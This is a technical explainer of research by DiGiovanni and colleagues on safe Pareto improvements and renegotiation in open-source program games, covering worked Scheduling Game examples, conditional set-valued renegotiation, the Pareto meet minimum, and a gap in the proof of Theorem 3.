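Yield still earns 1, so Demand is better whenever $r$ is above 0.5. If player 2 has submitted Demand and renegotiates, the players now meet in slot 3 and get (1, 1). Player 1 is no better off than before, and player 2 has lost two units.

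The players may also miss the meeting. With $r = 0.6$, player 1 expects 1.08 from demanding and so prefers it to yielding. By player 1's estimate, there is a 32% chance that player 2 demands and won't renegotiate, in which case both get 0. Without renegotiation, player 1 would have yielded and the two would certainly have met. On the same estimates, player 2's expected payoff falls from 3 to 0.68, while player 1's rises by only 0.08.

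More generally, with probability $q$ on Conditional, player 1 switches from yielding to demanding once $r$ exceeds $(1-3q)/(1-q)$. This threshold falls from about 0.78 at $q = 0.1$ to about 0.14 at $q = 0.3$, because player 1 is already closer to demanding when $q$ is higher.

The switch can also help both players. If both would have yielded without renegotiation, each would have picked the other's favourite slot and they would have missed each other. If both now demand and renegotiate to slot 3, each gets 1 instead of 0.

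### Why this is consistent with Proposition 2

Proposition 2 compares a program with its own wrapped version, with beliefs held fixed. It implies that wrapped Yield is at least as good for player 1 as plain Yield, and wrapped Demand at least as good as plain Demand. It doesn't imply that a player who would have chosen Yield will now choose wrapped Yield. In the example, player 1 rightly prefers wrapped Demand to both versions of Yield, given those beliefs.

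Proposition 2 holds even for player 2, who loses. Once player 1 has decided to demand, player 2 gets 1 by being willing to renegotiate and 0 otherwise. The players submit their programs independently, so player 2's actual choice doesn't affect $r$, which is only player 1's estimate. Player 2 would like that estimate to be lower but can't lower it by submitting a plain program.

The example doesn't contradict Proposition 1 either, because player 2's loss comes only from comparing the (1, 1) from wrapped (Demand, Demand) with the (1, 3) from a different pair of defaults, (Yield, Demand).

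Player 2 has more reason to fear losing bargaining power if they can influence player 1's estimate. If player 2 could credibly announce beforehand that they will never renegotiate, $r$ would fall to zero, player 1 would yield, and player 2 would get 3. A player who has a reputation to protect, or who can publish a program first, may therefore have a reason to refuse renegotiation that doesn't exist in the simultaneous game.

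### Participation independence

Suppose player 2 publishes a program first and player 1 reads it before choosing. If player 2 publishes plain Demand, player 1 yields and the payoffs are (1, 3). If player 2 instead wraps Demand with a function that turns a clash into a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2, player 1 can still yield and get 1, but does better by wrapping Demand with the same function. This leads to the coin toss, which gives each player 2 on average, so offering to renegotiate has reduced player 2's average payoff from 3 to 2.

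*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a remedy for settings like this, where players don't commit simultaneously. Each player uses the default program they would have used if the others had been unwilling to renegotiate, a condition called participation independence. They renegotiate only with players whose defaults also meet this condition. In the example, player 1 would have yielded if player 2 had been unwilling to renegotiate. If player 1 demands instead, player 2's program refuses the coin toss and both get 0, so player 1 yields and player 2 keeps the payoff of 3.

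For this to work, player 2's program must be able to determine what player 1 would have done in a situation that didn't arise. The text "always slot 1" is the same whether player 1 would have submitted it anyway or wrote it only after seeing the offer. DiGiovanni lists this among the open problems. A player who doesn't know precisely how the other side's commitment would have changed in response to different commitments may worry that others will exploit an offer to renegotiate.

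The evidence for the remedy is also thin. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, unpublished work on sequential games supports it, but needs stronger assumptions about beliefs than the simultaneous case does. DiGiovanni writes in the later research agenda that the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but that this needs a more precise check. One complication is that a player may try to influence the others by broadcasting a commitment first. More speculatively, advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs or the decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

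### What a player would have done with different beliefs

DiGiovanni notes that in the simultaneous game, participation independence holds for every pair of original programs. The players choose their programs independently, so player 1 would have submitted the same default if player 2 had submitted a plain program, and the wrapper leaves the demands in that default unchanged.

Participation independence therefore can't prevent the loss in the example with $q = 0.2$. Player 1 demands because its estimate of $r$ is high. It would have demanded even if player 2 had in fact been unwilling to renegotiate, unless it *believed* that player 2 was unwilling.

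DiGiovanni's second condition, foreknowledge independence, covers this. It requires a player to make the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part in the SPI. Player 1 violates this condition, since with $r = 0$ player 1 would have yielded. In DiGiovanni's illustration, an agent satisfies participation independence because it demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part. It violates foreknowledge independence because it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side wouldn't.

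The argument for participation independence is fairly simple. If the other side's demands don't depend on whether a player takes part, taking part can't weaken that player's bargaining position. DiGiovanni says that participation independence and the belief assumptions are enough for players to individually prefer SPIs in the simultaneous game. He finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider the condition important.

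The stronger condition protects a player if the other side refuses to renegotiate. Suppose an AI developer enables its system to renegotiate, and the system then demands more because it expects others to renegotiate too. If they don't, the developer has made conflict more likely. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 has switched from yielding to demanding, so if player 2 has submitted plain Demand, the payoffs fall from (1, 3) to (0, 0). If player 1 had satisfied foreknowledge independence, it would still have yielded.

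I expect the stronger condition to be much harder to meet, because it covers every decision a player made while expecting renegotiation to be available.

DiGiovanni quotes a remark by Oesterheld to this effect. It would be a problem if someone who plans to have an AI system manage their resources in 20 years made many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train their systems, because they knew the safeguard was coming.

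DiGiovanni presents the definitions of both conditions as working versions that he may not endorse after more thought, and he leaves open which condition the other side would insist on. The answer matters to developers because, if foreknowledge independence is necessary, an agent may have to adopt its safeguard before making any other bargaining commitments, at least when the safeguard is a surrogate goal (an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent really cares about).

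### Acting as if the safeguard did not exist

Critics of SPIs have pressed the same point with a story about bandits who ambush a caravan. The bandits normally carry real weapons. Under the proposed SPI, they come unarmed, and the caravan responds just as it would have responded to an armed demand. The merchant who sends the caravan decides beforehand whether it should give in or resist. The merchant's payoff comes first:

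| | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Both sides do better with the SPI whatever the merchant's instructions, so the bandits use it. But once they do, the merchant earns 9 by telling the caravan to resist and only 4 by telling it to give in. The players end up at (9, −1), which is worse for the bandits than the original arrangement, where the caravan gave in and each side got 3.

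Bandits who lose out will take up farming if they can get a payoff of 1 from it, and few people will mind their loss. But the second group could be rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and collect a fee from the caravan. If they leave, the route becomes dangerous. A merchant who still sends the caravan gets −1, so the merchant stays at home and gets 0, while the former rangers get 1. Both sides are worse off than at (3, 3), although the SPI improved every outcome it was applied to.

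For an SPI to work fully as intended, the players would have to choose their strategies as if it didn't exist. This is hard to verify, because a merchant could make the caravan's instructions more aggressive without leaving evidence of why. The change also need not be deliberate. If many merchants send caravans and copy whichever instructions earn the most, instructions to resist will spread once most bandits come unarmed.

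The bandits also have a reason to refuse the SPI if the merchant can predict their choice. A merchant who foresees armed bandits will tell the caravan to give in, which earns the bandits 3 instead of −1. If the two sides meet repeatedly, the threat of going back to real weapons could keep the caravan giving in, and both sides could get 4 each time. Whether the SPI helps depends on what the players can observe and how often they meet, which the table doesn't show.

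The requirement is easier to meet when someone else does the bargaining and has no stake in the safeguard. Two companies that each send a lawyer to negotiate could agree to soften the consequences of failed talks, but still pay the lawyers as if there were no such agreement. The lawyers would then have the same incentives as before. But a company that knows failed talks will do less harm may choose a more aggressive lawyer.

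## Accepting a set of outcomes instead of a single one

The programs described so far renegotiate only if both players' functions return the same outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues relax this requirement by letting each player accept several outcomes. Each program has a renegotiation set, which contains every outcome the player would accept in place of the default. The outcomes in both players' sets form the agreement set. If the agreement set isn't empty, a shared rule called the selection function picks one outcome from it, and both programs play their parts of that outcome.

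The selection function has to pick an outcome that is Pareto-efficient within the agreement set, but that outcome may still be inefficient in the game as a whole. For example, if slot 3 is the only outcome both players accept, they meet in slot 3 even if another slot would be better for both.

### Holding out for slot 1 without giving up slot 3

Suppose both players have Demand as their default, so that each would get 0. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, player 1 accepts slot 1, which is worth (3, 1), and everything Pareto-worse than it. Among the three possible meetings, this means slots 1 and 3. Player 1 thinks that slot 2 is probably the only efficient outcome player 2 will accept, but sees some chance that player 2 will accept slot 1 as well. In either case, player 2 also accepts slot 3. The table compares player 1's set with two narrower ones:

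| | Player 1 accepts only slot 1 | Player 1 accepts only slot 3 | Player 1 accepts slots 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 accepts slots 2 and 3** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 2 accepts all three slots** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |

In the bottom right cell, the agreement set contains slots 1 and 3. Every selection function picks slot 1, because player 1 gets 3 instead of 1 and player 2 gets 1 either way.

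Let $w$ be the probability that player 2 accepts all three slots. Player 1 then expects $3w$ from accepting only slot 1, 1 from accepting only slot 3, and $3w + (1-w) = 1 + 2w$ from accepting both. Accepting both is better than either alternative for any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1. Because player 1 can accept a set, they don't have to choose between a good chance of some meeting and a smaller chance of the best one, as they would if they had to name a single outcome.

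Player 1 has no reason to add slot 2. If player 2 accepts only slots 2 and 3, player 1 gets 1 in either slot. If player 2 accepts all three, adding slot 2 puts both (3, 1) and (1, 3) in the agreement set, and the selection function might pick the second, which would cost player 1 two points.

If each player accepts their own favourite slot and slot 3, they meet in slot 3 without having agreed on it beforehand. But if player 1 accepts only slots 1 and 3 and player 2 accepts only slot 2, the agreement set is empty and they clash. The minimum payoff that DiGiovanni and colleagues claim for renegotiation therefore depends on each player having a reason to accept outcomes that the other will also accept.

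### Why a fixed set can backfire

So far, player 1's set has been the same against every opponent. Suppose now that the players can use joint lotteries, and that player 1 accepts only one lottery in place of a clash, with an 80% chance of meeting in slot 1 and a 20% chance of not meeting. This lottery is worth 2.4 to player 1 and 0.8 to player 2. Player 1 considers adding slot 3 to its set, which is worth 1 to each player.

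If player 2 accepts only slot 3, player 1 also accepting it raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 1. But if player 2 accepts both slot 3 and the lottery, the players would agree on the lottery even if player 1 didn't accept slot 3. Accepting it adds a second outcome to the agreement set. Neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the selection function may pick slot 3, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 instead of 2.4.

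If these are the only two possibilities and the selection function would pick slot 3, adding it is worthwhile only if player 1 thinks the first possibility has a probability above about 58%. DiGiovanni and colleagues show the same problem in a diagram.

Insisting on the lottery is odd, since both players would do better if they were sure to meet in slot 1. The problem arises only with deals like this one, which give player 2 less than 1. A deal that gives player 1 more than 1 and player 2 at least 1 is a Pareto improvement on slot 3, so no selection function would pick slot 3 over it. But DiGiovanni and colleagues want a modification that players would be willing to make to any program they had in mind, including one with a badly chosen set.

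Player 1 can avoid the problem by accepting slot 3 only from an opponent who won't accept the lottery. This requires player 1's set to depend on how player 2's program renegotiates.

### Sets that depend on the other player's function

The formal definition allows for this. Write $\mathcal{R}^i$ for the set of renegotiation functions open to player $i$, and $C(\mathcal{A})$ for the closed sets of action profiles. A set-valued renegotiation function $\mathrm{RN}^i$ takes two inputs, the other player's function $\mathrm{RN}^j$ and a default outcome $a$, and returns a set of outcomes:

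$$\mathrm{RN}^i : \mathcal{R}^j \times \mathcal{A} \to C(\mathcal{A}).$$

For every function $\mathrm{RN}^j$ that the other player might use, it has to meet two conditions:

1. For every default outcome $a$ and every $a'$ in $\mathrm{RN}^i(\mathrm{RN}^j, a)$, each player's payoff from $a'$ is at least as high as from $a$.
2. For at least one $a$ and at least one $a'$ in $\mathrm{RN}^i(\mathrm{RN}^j, a)$, some player's payoff from $a'$ is higher than from $a$.

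These are the two conditions for an ordinary renegotiation function, applied to the members of a set. The sets have to be closed, meaning they include their boundary points, because otherwise there might be no efficient outcome to pick. For example, suppose the agreement set contained every lottery between the players meeting in slot 1 and not meeting, except the one where they are certain to meet. Whichever lottery the selection function picked, another one in the set would be better for both players.

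The second condition is slightly too strict for how DiGiovanni and colleagues use the definition. In the proof of their main theorem, they represent a player who never renegotiates by a function that always returns the empty set. This function fails the second condition because it never returns an improvement for anyone. Dropping the condition here does no harm, because an empty set leads both programs to play the default outcome.

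Since each function takes the other as an input, the two could also loop forever. Player 1's function might try to work out which outcomes player 2 will accept while player 2's function tries to work out the same about player 1. If each waits for the other's answer, neither will return a set. DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the new programs halt, as they already do for the original programs. In the lottery example, player 2's set is fixed, so player 1's function can read it without looping.

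### The program, line by line

Algorithm 2 in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper puts these parts together. They call it conditional set-valued renegotiation, or CSR. A CSR program for player 1 contains a default program $p_1^{\text{def}}$ and a set-valued renegotiation function $\mathrm{RN}^1$. Against player 2's program $p_2$, it does the following:

1. Check whether $p_2$ is also a CSR program, whatever its default program and renegotiation function. If it isn't, run $p_1^{\text{def}}$ on $p_2$, play the resulting action, and stop.
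2. If it is, run the two default programs on each other to find the default outcome $\hat{a}$.
3. Work out both players' renegotiation sets for this outcome, and find the agreement set $I = \mathrm{RN}^1(\mathrm{RN}^2, \hat{a}) \cap \mathrm{RN}^2(\mathrm{RN}^1, \hat{a})$.
4. If $I$ isn't empty, replace $\hat{a}$ with $\mathrm{sel}(I)$, the outcome that the selection function picks from it.
5. Play player 1's part of $\hat{a}$.

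If the agreement set is empty, step 4 changes nothing, so in step 5 the program plays its part of the default outcome.

Suppose both defaults are Demand, and each player accepts their own favourite slot and slot 3. In step 2, both programs find that the defaults would clash at (slot 1, slot 2). In step 3, they find that slot 3 is the only outcome in both sets, so the selection function picks it and both programs play slot 3.

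The main change from the earlier renegotiation program is in step 3, which requires only that the two sets overlap. If every set contains exactly one outcome, the two programs do the same thing. Neither player can end up worse off than at the default outcome, because every outcome in the agreement set is in both players' sets.

However, an offer that helps against one opponent can encourage another to be less accommodating. Suppose player 1 at first accepts only slot 1. Player 2 then gets 1 by accepting slot 1 and 0 by refusing it. If player 1 also accepts slot 3 from anyone who uses a CSR program, player 2 gets 1 whether or not it accepts slot 1. If player 2 refuses slot 1, player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

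Lukas Finnveden raised this objection to the way DiGiovanni and colleagues use Algorithm 2 to secure a minimum payoff. DiGiovanni has since written that the algorithm needs reworking, because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally and so invites exploitation. The proposed repair is to make the offer conditional on the other player not renegotiating more aggressively because of it. DiGiovanni expects this to be straightforward but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works. *Update for readers*, a note added to the paper's summary for a wider audience, more cautiously describes the repair as promising but uncertain.

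### When adding an acceptable outcome backfires

Even if nobody exploits a larger set, the selection function can make a player regret offering one. Suppose the function follows a seemingly fair rule and picks, from the efficient outcomes in the agreement set, the one where the players' payoffs are closest together.

Suppose the agreement set contains slot 3, worth (1, 1), and the earlier lottery, worth (2.4, 0.8). Both are efficient within the set. The payoffs are equal in slot 3 and differ by 1.6 in the lottery, so the rule picks slot 3.

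Player 1 is also willing to accept slot 2, worth (1, 3), but player 2 has left it out of their set. If player 2 adds it, slot 3 is no longer efficient within the agreement set, because slot 2 gives player 2 more and player 1 the same. That leaves the lottery and slot 2, where the payoffs differ by 2. The rule picks the lottery, so adding their favourite slot lowers player 2's payoff from 1 to 0.8.

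DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by requiring the selection function to be transitive. Take any agreement set $S$, and add a set $S'$ of outcomes that are each at least as good for every player as $\mathrm{sel}(S)$. The selection function is transitive if, for every such $S$ and $S'$,

$$u_i(\mathrm{sel}(S \cup S')) \ge u_i(\mathrm{sel}(S)) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

In the example, $S$ contains slot 3 and the lottery, $\mathrm{sel}(S)$ is slot 3, and $S'$ contains slot 2. A transitive rule that first picked slot 3 would have to give each player at least 1 after slot 2 is added, so it would pick slot 2.

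Transitive rules are easy to find. One picks the outcome with the highest total payoff and breaks ties by a fixed order. More generally, a rule is transitive if it ranks outcomes by a score that goes up whenever one player gains and the other doesn't lose, again with a fixed order for ties. The equal-payoffs rule doesn't use such a score, because moving from slot 3 to slot 2 hurts nobody but makes the payoffs less equal.

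The transitivity requirement matters because the argument for a minimum payoff relies on each player adding outcomes to their set. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives a similar case in which Alice and Bob both enlarge their sets and a non-transitive rule then picks the outcome most favourable to Alice. If Bob expected this, he would have a reason not to add anything.

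### Choosing the rule

The two programs must also use the same selection function. Suppose the default outcome is a meeting in slot 3, and both players are willing to move to slot 1 or slot 2. If player 1's program picked slot 1 and player 2's picked slot 2, they would miss each other and get 0 instead of 1. Step 1 of Algorithm 2 prevents this by counting a program as a CSR program only if it uses the same selection function. If the selection functions differ, the players use their default programs and don't renegotiate.

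If both players accept all three slots, player 1 would like a rule that picks slot 1, and player 2 a rule that picks slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this disagreement doesn't bring back the bargaining problem, because the players can translate any way of bargaining under one rule into an equivalent way of bargaining under another.

Suppose a pair of renegotiation functions leads to the outcome $a^*$ under the rule $\mathrm{sel}$. The translation replaces both functions with ones that return only the set $\{a^*\}$ for the same default outcome. The agreement set then has just one member, so any other rule $\mathrm{sel}'$ must pick it too. For example, if both players accept all three slots and the rule favours player 1, they meet in slot 1. They can reach the same outcome under a rule that favours player 2 if both accept only slot 1.

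To show why this would help players settle on a selection function, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a procedure in which each player submits a family of CSR programs, one for every possible selection function, all with the same default. At the same time, an arbitrarily chosen player names a selection function. The others then name one in turn. If they all name the same one, the players use their programs for it, and otherwise they use their defaults. If the players expect to do equally well under every selection function, nobody has a reason to reject the first player's choice.

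But the translation shows only that the same outcomes are possible under every rule. The argument also needs players to expect the same distribution of outcomes under every rule. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* calls this assumption reasonable because a player whom the rule disadvantages can choose a narrower set. In the example, if the rule favours player 2, player 1 can leave out slot 2 and still get slot 1 from an opponent who accepts it. Players would therefore expect each other to bargain just as hard whatever the rule.

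This is plausible for players who understand the translation and expect others to use it, but a player could reasonably believe otherwise. A rule that favours player 1 might make player 2 more inclined to give way, because it suggests that others expect player 1 to do better. Suppose player 1 accepts slots 1 and 3, and thinks player 2 will accept slot 1 with probability 0.6 under a rule that favours player 1, but only 0.4 under one that favours player 2. If player 2 otherwise accepts only slots 2 and 3, player 1 expects a payoff of 2.2 under the first rule and 1.8 under the second.

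Player 1 prefers the first rule only because of how they expect player 2 to respond to it. Neither rule ever has to resolve a conflict between the players here, because slot 1 is the only efficient outcome in the agreement set whenever player 2 accepts it. If player 2 has similar beliefs and prefers the second rule, the players again have something to bargain over. In the procedure above, player 2 might still accept player 1's rule to avoid a clash between the defaults, but then each player would want to name the rule first.

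If the assumption does hold, the players still have to settle on the same rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it is a pure coordination problem, in which the players want to match and don't mind which option they choose. They compare it to choosing a programming language for programs that check each other's text. Such problems are usually easy to solve if the players can talk beforehand or follow a published standard. Without either, players who submit their programs independently can still choose different rules. If there were ten equally obvious rules and each player picked one at random, they would match one time in ten.

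## The minimum payoff that renegotiation is claimed to guarantee

Players who accept sets of outcomes can still clash if their sets don't overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that, however hard the players bargain, each has reason to accept one particular kind of improvement, and that if both do, neither gets less than a certain minimum. That minimum is the least a player gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. Write $E$ for the set of efficient action profiles. The Pareto meet minimum, or PMM, is the pair of payoffs

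$$\mathbf{u}^{\mathrm{PMM}} = \Big(\min_{a \in E} u_1(a),\; \min_{a \in E} u_2(a)\Big).$$

The two minima usually come from different outcomes. In the Scheduling Game with joint lotteries, the Pareto frontier is the straight line from slot 1, with payoffs (3, 1), to slot 2, with payoffs (1, 3). On this line, player 1 does worst in slot 2 and player 2 does worst in slot 1, each getting 1. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), which is also what the players get in slot 3. If slot 3 didn't exist, they could still get 1 each on average from a lottery that gives slot 1 with 25% probability, slot 2 with 25% and no meeting with 50%.

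The name comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied games where players can talk before they play. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Rabin showed that players in a bargaining problem get at least the PMM if they know each other's strategies, but can get less if their beliefs may be wrong. Subjective equilibrium is closer to the second case, so the result for program games needs a different argument.

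### The Costly War game

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* introduces the argument with two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that have to divide a territory worth 100 units. They can split it any way they like, but if they don't agree, they fight a war and each gets −50. Each nation's worst efficient outcome is the one where the other takes the whole territory and it gets 0, so the PMM is (0, 0).

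The nations can't communicate beforehand, and each commits to a bargaining strategy without knowing the other's. Aliceland might think Bobbesia will very probably concede only to a demand for the entire territory, in which case Aliceland's best strategy is to demand all of it. If Bobbesia thinks the same about Aliceland, they go to war.

Each nation can now name an outcome to replace the war. The replacement takes effect only if both name the same one. Each nation also commits to bargain exactly as it would have without a replacement. If the bargaining succeeds, the replacement makes no difference. If it fails, both nations gain from any replacement that gives each more than −50. Among replacements that give neither nation more than 0, both prefer (0, 0), so they have nothing to bargain over unless one of them asks for more than 0.

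The guarantee depends heavily on the commitment to bargain as before. The summary also gives a weaker version, in which Aliceland bargains the same way with or without the replacement but accepts it only if Bobbesia does too. Aliceland must also believe that if Bobbesia doesn't, Bobbesia will bargain as it would have if Aliceland had proposed no replacement.

If the argument works, it rules out the worst conflicts. The paper's example is mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they will avoid annihilation.

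### The Pareto meet projection

In the Costly War game, both nations start from the same bad outcome. In general, players can miss the minimum in different ways, and one of them may already be above it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore define the improvements a player should accept separately for each outcome. Player $i$'s Pareto meet projection, or PMP, of an outcome $a$ is the set

$$\mathrm{PMP}_i(a) = \big\{\tilde{a} : u_i(\tilde{a}) \ge \max\{u_i^{\mathrm{PMM}}, u_i(a)\} \;\text{ and }\; u_j(\tilde{a}) = \max\{u_j^{\mathrm{PMM}}, u_j(a)\}\big\}.$$

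The projection raises the other player's payoff to the PMM if it was below that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Player $i$ must also get at least the PMM, and can gain any amount beyond that.

For a missed meeting, player 1's projection contains every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1, from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Player 2's projection runs from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so the two projections share only (1, 1). The table also shows the projections of three other outcomes, including the previous section's lottery with an 80% chance of slot 1 and a 20% chance of no meeting.

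| Outcome | Player 1's projection | Player 2's projection | Common point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meeting: (0, 0) | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | (1, 1) to (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| 80/20 lottery: (2.4, 0.8) | (2.4, 1) to (3, 1) | (2.4, 1) to (2.4, 1.6) | (2.4, 1) |
| A lottery worth (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Slot 1: (3, 1) | (3, 1) only | (3, 1) only | (3, 1) |

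At the common point, each player gets the higher of the PMM and their previous payoff. In the 80/20 lottery, player 2 was 0.2 below the PMM and player 1 was well above it, so only player 2 gains. At (1.5, 1.5), both players are already above the PMM, so the common point leaves their payoffs unchanged, even though they could do better.

Without slot 3 or lotteries, player 1's projection of a missed meeting would contain only slot 1 and player 2's only slot 2, so the two projections would have no outcome in common. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid such gaps by assuming that the players have a continuous range of actions, and note that joint randomization can supply one.

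### Adding the projection to a program

A player uses the projection by adding it to their renegotiation set. Take a CSR program $p_i$, the kind that accepts a set of outcomes, and an opponent's CSR program $p_j$. Let $a(p)$ be the outcome these two programs would reach, after any renegotiation between them. The PMP-extension of $p_i$, written $\tilde{p}_i$, is the same program with one change to its set:

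$$\widetilde{\mathrm{RN}}^i(\mathrm{RN}^j, \hat{a}) = \mathrm{RN}^i(\mathrm{RN}^j, \hat{a}) \cup \mathrm{PMP}_i(a(p)).$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is again the default outcome. The extended program computes the outcome the original would have reached against this opponent and adds its projection. The added outcome therefore varies with the opponent, which would be impossible with a fixed set.

The table shows how this works if both players have Demand as their default and player 1's original program accepts only the 80/20 lottery:

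| Player 2 accepts | Original result | Player 1 adds | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 2 | 0, 0 | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | 0, 0 |
| Slot 3 | 0, 0 | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Slot 3 and the lottery | 2.4, 0.8 | (2.4, 1) to (3, 1) | 2.4, 0.8 |
| Slot 1 and the lottery | 2.4, 0.8 | (2.4, 1) to (3, 1) | 3, 1 |

If player 2 accepts slot 3 and the lottery, just adding slot 3 to player 1's set could have reduced player 1's payoff from 2.4 to 1. The extension avoids this because, against that opponent, it adds only outcomes worth at least 2.4 to player 1. But the players still clash if player 2 accepts only slot 2. So although player 1 can adopt the extension unilaterally, getting the minimum payoff also depends on player 2.

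### What players have to believe

The claim that players want to extend their programs rests on Assumption 8, which has two parts. The first applies the earlier no-punishment assumption to CSR programs. If $p_i$ isn't a CSR program, and a player uses it in equilibrium or expects to face it, then $p_i$ responds to every CSR program $p_j$ as it would to the default inside $p_j$, that is, $p_i(p_j) = p_i(p_j^{\text{def}})$.

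The second part concerns the extension. For every CSR program $p_j$ that player $i$ thinks possible, and every default outcome $a$,

$$\mathrm{RN}^j(\widetilde{\mathrm{RN}}^i, a) = \mathrm{RN}^j(\mathrm{RN}^i, a) \cup V \quad \text{for some } V \subseteq \mathrm{PMP}_i(a(p)).$$

Player $j$'s program can accept some of the added outcomes in response to the extension, but it can't change its set in any other way. For example, if player 1's extension adds slot 3, player 2's program can also accept slot 3, but it can't stop accepting slot 1.

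DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this by pointing out that none of the outcomes the extension adds is both better for player 2 and worse for player 1 than the original outcome. They infer that player 2 has no reason to respond in a way that hurts player 1.

Theorem 3 starts from a subjective equilibrium in which at least one player gets less than the PMM. It assumes that the players' beliefs satisfy Assumption 8 and that the selection function is transitive, so adding improvements to the agreement set can't leave anyone worse off. According to the theorem, if both players replace their programs with the PMP-extensions, the new programs are still a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and each player gets at least the PMM.

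### The proof, case by case

The proof first turns every program into a CSR program. A program that never renegotiates becomes the default of a CSR program that always returns the empty set. By the first part of Assumption 8, this doesn't change how it plays.

Next, we fix one program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit and check whether player 2 accepts anything in player 1's projection. There are three possibilities.

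- *Player 2 accepts nothing in the projection.* By the second part of Assumption 8, player 2's set is the same as before, and so is the agreement set. The outcome doesn't change. In the table, this happens if player 2 accepts only slot 2, or slot 3 and the lottery.
- *Player 2 accepts part of the projection, and the players had already agreed on something.* The agreement set gains some outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the original one. Because the selection function is transitive, the new outcome is also at least as good for both. If player 2 accepts slot 1 and the lottery, the result moves from (2.4, 0.8) to (3, 1).
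- *Player 2 accepts part of the projection, and the players had not agreed on anything.* The new agreement set contains only outcomes from the projection, so whichever one the selection function picks is at least as good for both as the default outcome. If player 2 accepts only slot 3, both players now get 1 instead of 0.

Player 1 therefore never loses by extending its program, whichever of these programs player 2 submits. The same argument applies to player 2. Since each original program was optimal, its extension is too, so the players are still in subjective equilibrium.

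DiGiovanni and colleagues then argue by contradiction that two extended programs give each player at least the PMM. If the programs gave a player less, both would accept the common point of the two projections of that outcome. The agreement set would therefore be nonempty, and the programs would have settled on an outcome that gives each player at least the PMM.

As with Proposition 2, players only weakly prefer the new program, and DiGiovanni and colleagues again break the tie with an assumption. This time they assume that players accept more outcomes whenever doing so does not make them worse off.

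Proposition 4 restates the result as a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). If both players wrap their default programs in CSR programs whose sets include these projections, each player $i$ gets at least $\max\{U_i(p^{\text{def}}),\, u_i^{\mathrm{PMM}}\}$, where $U_i(p^{\text{def}})$ is player $i$'s payoff from the defaults. This would partly solve the SPI selection problem, since the players would be sure of the minimum without agreeing on a particular improvement.

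### Two players who both give way

The last step of the proof has a gap. It assumes that each extended program accepts the projection of the outcome that the *two extended programs* reach together. But by definition, player 1's extension adds the projection of the outcome that player 1's *original* program would have reached against player 2's extended program, and the two outcomes can differ.

When two players' defaults clash, both can get 0 because they are too obliging. This happens if player 1 accepts only slot 2 and player 2 accepts only slot 1, since the sets of slots they accept don't overlap.

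Now both players extend their programs. Against player 1's original program, player 2's extension adds everything from (1, 1) to (1, 3), which includes slot 2. Player 1's original program would therefore meet player 2's extended program in slot 2. That outcome is efficient, so its projection contains nothing new, and player 1's extended program still accepts only slot 2. By the same reasoning, player 2's extended program still accepts only slot 1, so the players clash again and get 0 each.

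The beliefs behind this are reasonable enough. If player 1 is sure that player 2 demands slot 2 and accepts nothing else, accepting slot 2 is the best player 1 can do. Neither player expects the other's set to change in response to an extension, so the second part of Assumption 8 also holds. Taken literally, the definition therefore doesn't guarantee the minimum payoff in this case.

One possible repair is for each program to ignore both extensions and project the outcome that the two original programs would have reached. Starting from (0, 0), player 1 would add slots 1 and 3, and player 2 would add slots 2 and 3. All three slots would then be in the agreement set, and the selection function would pick slot 1 or slot 2. But this changes the definition, so the proof that extending never lowers a player's payoff would need to be rechecked. DiGiovanni and colleagues don't discuss this case.

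### Why players would add this much and no more

Even if accepting more outcomes prevents clashes, players may not accept everything, because a more generous offer gives the other player a reason to bargain harder.

Suppose player 1's set runs from slot 3 to slot 1, and player 2 is willing to accept slot 1. The players meet in slot 1 and get (3, 1). If player 1 also accepts a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2, player 2 can drop slot 1 from their set, insist on the toss and get 2 instead of 1. Player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 2. Player 2 can't gain in this way when player 1 adds outcomes from the projection, because each of them gives player 2 exactly 1.

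Each player would need to add only the outcome in their projection that is worst for them to get the guarantee, which is (1, 1) after a missed meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues have each player add the whole projection because its other outcomes are better for that player.

A player might also be less generous and add only their favourite outcome, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call a self-favouring extension. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 would add slot 1 and player 2 would add slot 2. An argument much like the proof of Theorem 3 shows that this doesn't hurt the player who does it either. But if both players add only their favourite outcome, they still miscoordinate.

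The paper gives two replies. First, any program can be PMP-extended, including one that already has a self-favouring extension, so players can combine the two. Even a player whose final program is self-favouring has an incentive to use a PMP-extended program as its default. Second, it is reasonable to assume that if two programs have the same expected payoff, players prefer the one that accepts more, which favours the full projection.

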